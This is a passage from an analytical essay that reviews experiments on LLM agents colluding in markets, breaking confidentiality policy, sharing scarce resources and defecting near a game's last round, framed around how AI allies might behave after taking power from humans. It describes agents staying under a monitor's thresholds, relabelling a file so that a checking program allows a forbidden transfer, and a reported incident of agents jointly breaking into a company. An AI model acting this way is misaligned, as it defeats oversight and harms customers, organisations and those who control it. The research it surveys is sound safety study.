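*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) later reported that severe collusion in the experiment fell from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs, with no reliable gain from the written ban. The original results support this. The ban reduced the number of severe cases from 45 to 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grok-4 Fast colluded less with the ban in its prompt, while GPT-5 Mini colluded more. Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings.

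The threat of punishment was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so most agents broke the rules and paid fines before they changed course, if they did. The program also monitored the same two market features that the researchers used to score collusion. Some agents may therefore have learned to stay under its thresholds without competing much harder, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

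Their condition for deterrence is

pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round, p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected cost of that penalty. In the example above, collusion brings in an extra 356 a round. A 35 per cent fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so colluding stops paying once the chance of a fine exceeds about 56 per cent. In the model of the losing faction, S would be part of c, the cost of fighting.

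This is the best experimental evidence that an outside enforcer can restrain AI agents where a written promise does not. It also fits what happened in Slovakia, where Mečiar could ignore the political terms of the Europe Agreement because the EU never enforced them. But the researchers built and ran the enforcer themselves. They tried several versions and chose one that reduced severe collusion before collecting the results. The firms could not bribe, attack or switch off the program. AI systems that had just removed human control would have to build their own enforcer, and the experiment does not test whether they could.

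The enforcer's task was also different from preventing a purge, because it stopped two rivals from cooperating at their customers' expense. Firms that divide a market leave each other alone, much as Klaus and Mečiar did when they divided Czechoslovakia. Half of the runs without rules ended in severe collusion, so these agents often divided the market peacefully without an enforcer and without talking. Their case was unusually easy, though, because neither firm could seize the other's factories.

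### When a written rule is enough

Written rules worked better in a later experiment. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), an AI agent planned a task that involved a confidential file. The agent could give the work to a specialist in its own organisation or send the file to a better one outside, which the organisation's policy forbade without approval. With no rules in the prompt, the agent broke the policy in 46 of 384 runs. With a detailed written rule, it broke the policy in none of 384. One version of a program that checked each action before allowing it still let through 22 violations in 384 runs.

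All 22 violations occurred in scenarios where the agent could change the file's format or label to make the transfer look permitted. The program checked the altered record and allowed the transfer. A second version, which checked the original restriction, allowed no violations. An enforcer that relies on records its subjects can change is therefore weak, and this would matter a great deal if the subjects were better at computing than whoever built it.

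The two experiments probably produced different results for written bans because agents gave up so little by obeying in the second. An agent scored 9 points if it asked for approval and 10 if it broke the rule. In the market, obeying the ban meant giving up a steady profit, and an agent that obeyed alone risked losing ground to a rival that did not. The confidential-file task had no rival, since only the planning agent made decisions. Former allies competing for control of all the world's computers would be in a situation much more like the market, with far more to gain from breaking a rule. Abdullah X also warns against using these results to rank prompts and programs in general, because the treatments differed in what the agents knew as well as in how the rules were enforced.

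### AgentCity's laws and votes

Neither experiment let the agents make their own rules, but *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system that would. The system separates powers much as a constitution does. Agents with different owners vote on rules for dividing up work, software carries out the rules, and a panel of humans judges disputes. The rules are programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single participant controls.

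Each agent casts one vote by ranking all the proposals. The proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins. Owners must put down a deposit for every agent, which makes it expensive to enter many copies. The software also checks for suspiciously similar rankings, a sign that agents are voting as a bloc. If the judges find misconduct by an agent, its human owner loses money.

In the planned test, 200 agents will share a pool of resources for 200 rounds. Ruan and Zhang will compare an economy without rules, one with rules only in the prompts, one with enforced contracts, and the full system with payments and judges, running each ten times. They will prompt 60 per cent of the agents to be cooperative, 25 per cent to be self-interested and 15 per cent to be hostile. Halfway through, they will remove 20 agents with good reputations and add 15 hostile ones, including five instructed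 to vote identically. They will also declare one finished project a failure. Ruan and Zhang predict that the full system will complete more than 80 per cent of its projects and the economy without rules fewer than 40 per cent.

As of April 2026, AgentCity had reported no results beyond a pilot with five agents, so it is so far a design and a set of predictions. Even if it succeeded completely, we would learn little about losing power, because its agents vote on how to organise work and nobody wins or loses an office. Humans have also fixed the voting procedure in advance, so the agents cannot change it. The five hostile voters are an easy test too, since a more careful bloc would vary its rankings.

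Ruan and Zhang concede that their system has no defence left if the judges fail and most of the agents are hostile. After a takeover, the human judges would be gone, and fining an agent's owner would achieve nothing.

### Agents sharing a scarce resource

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (February 2026), Mori and Johnson tested agents that had no enforcer and could not communicate. The study uses the El Farol problem, named after a bar that people enjoy only when it is not too crowded. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request a unit of a resource such as electricity, with only one or two units available. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back when there was not enough. Otherwise, it lost a point.

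In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, the agents often did worse than chance. With four agents and two units, large models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds and small models in 53.8 per cent. Agents tossing a fair coin would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent. Mori and Johnson caution that the large and small models differed in other ways, including the personalities in their prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that more capable models are worse at sharing.

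The agents formed no alliances, despite the word "tribalism" in the title, and did not know who the other players were. The tribes are groups that the researchers found afterwards when they sorted 154 agents by behaviour. Nearly half asked for the resource in most rounds and seldom got it. About a quarter asked less often and did best. The rest asked so seldom that they went without for long stretches, in three cases for all 100 rounds.

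Mori and Johnson suggest that similar models reason alike and therefore all make requests at once. If there are N agents, each pair's choices have a correlation of ρ, and each agent makes requests at the same average rate, then the variance of total demand is

1 + (N − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent agents. With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, it is two and a half times as large. After a takeover, the similarity that Ruthenis expects to help very capable systems coordinate could lead less capable ones to reach for the same resource.

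The data support a simpler explanation, at least for the runs in which every agent had the same personality. The optimistic agents seem mostly to have asked too often, as one might expect, since their prompt told them that the bar probably wouldn't be too crowded. These runs had three agents and one unit, and overload ranged from 25 per cent of rounds for cautious agents to 89 per cent for optimistic ones. By the researchers' measure, the agents' choices were barely correlated. Three agents that each independently made a request 80 per cent of the time would overload the system in about 90 per cent of rounds.

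### What happens when the last round is near

The fronts' losing factions had a reason to be patient only if they expected another election. Repeated games with a known last round can show whether AI agents also behave worse when they know no round will follow.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a ten-round version of the Cournot market played by two agents running Google's Gemini Pro. If both agents chose a quantity of 5, each earned 25 points a round. If both chose 3.75, each earned 28.1, but an agent that raised its quantity while the other stayed at 3.75 could earn 31.6. Both began at 5. One agent cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75.

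In a separate test, the experimenters made one player cheat in round 6. The other agent retaliated at once by raising its quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the cheater made a large concession. The agents therefore restored peace after a breach, unlike Gamsakhurdia and Kitovani. But in a game where the experimenters did not intervene, one agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and took whatever profit it could in the last round.

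Yao and colleagues estimate how much weight an agent gave its rival's profit, where 1 means it valued that profit as much as its own. They model this weight as falling steadily as fewer rounds remain, but their reported figures look more like a late drop, from 1 in round 5 to 0.6 in round 9 and 0 in round 10. This matters because agents that cooperate fully until the end is close give little warning that they will stop.

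Cooperation also depended on the agents being roughly equal. When one valued the good much more than the other, both abruptly went back to pursuing their own profit. In games with more players, agents cooperated if they could see each rival's move but behaved erratically if they could see only the total. Fearon's argument for elections likewise depends on everyone being able to see a breach. However, it is uncertain how far these results reflect the models' own tendencies. In a companion game about sharing network capacity, the prompt explained the benefits of cooperation and told the agents to match a cooperative rival and punish a selfish one. Agents told to consider only the current round did not cooperate.

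*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a three-player game. In each of ten rounds, each agent could keep 10 points or put them into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided equally among the three. When the multiplier was 2, an agent got back only 6.67 of the 10 points it contributed, although the three together earned the most when everyone contributed. The agents knew when the game would end.

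About 40 to 60 per cent of the agents contributed in the early rounds. Contributions then fell to a low level by the end, though a higher multiplier kept them up for longer. The agents mostly stopped contributing at about the same time, so few were left supporting the others. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all fairly old by now, and each average comes from only six to ten runs.

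The same researchers also ran a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The late collapse was not general in this game, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to become more cooperative as the rounds went on. A known ending therefore does not always make AI agents turn on each other, but it did in the pool game and in Yao's market. That is enough to worry about if AI allies came to see victory over humans as the last round in which they needed one another, because they might then start preparing to fight each other before they had won.

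### No agent could destroy another

In the completed experiments, no player could delete a rival or permanently replace it. The harshest penalty in the Cournot market was a short suspension, after which the firm could compete again. A losing agent was therefore always much like a parliamentary opposition, and the experiments cannot show what it would do if it expected a purge.

A firm that did well in one round could not use its profits to buy out its rival or rewrite the rules. The agents pursued points because their prompts told them to, and nothing suggests that they wanted power outside the game. These agents only paid the monitoring program's fines, but a system that wanted such power would have a reason to disable the program.

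The roles assigned in prompts also determined much of what happened. When Huynh and colleagues told agents to be selfish, contributions to the common pool fell to 2 per cent or less. Mori and Johnson's cautious and optimistic agents differed just as clearly. Many of the players were copies of one model, and even different models have learned from much the same text. Systems that acquired their aims separately might find it harder to understand each other, or have less reason to be fair. Ten or even a hundred rounds is also a short time to learn whether a rival keeps its word.

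None of these studies had agents ally against a common opponent and then keep playing after its defeat. Such an experiment would be the closest laboratory version of the break-up of Solidarity or Civic Forum, and researchers could run it with and without a further round to wait for, an enforcer, or a player that could eliminate the others. Asaria and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which large numbers of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face, but this is evidence about how AI agents form an alliance, not what follows.
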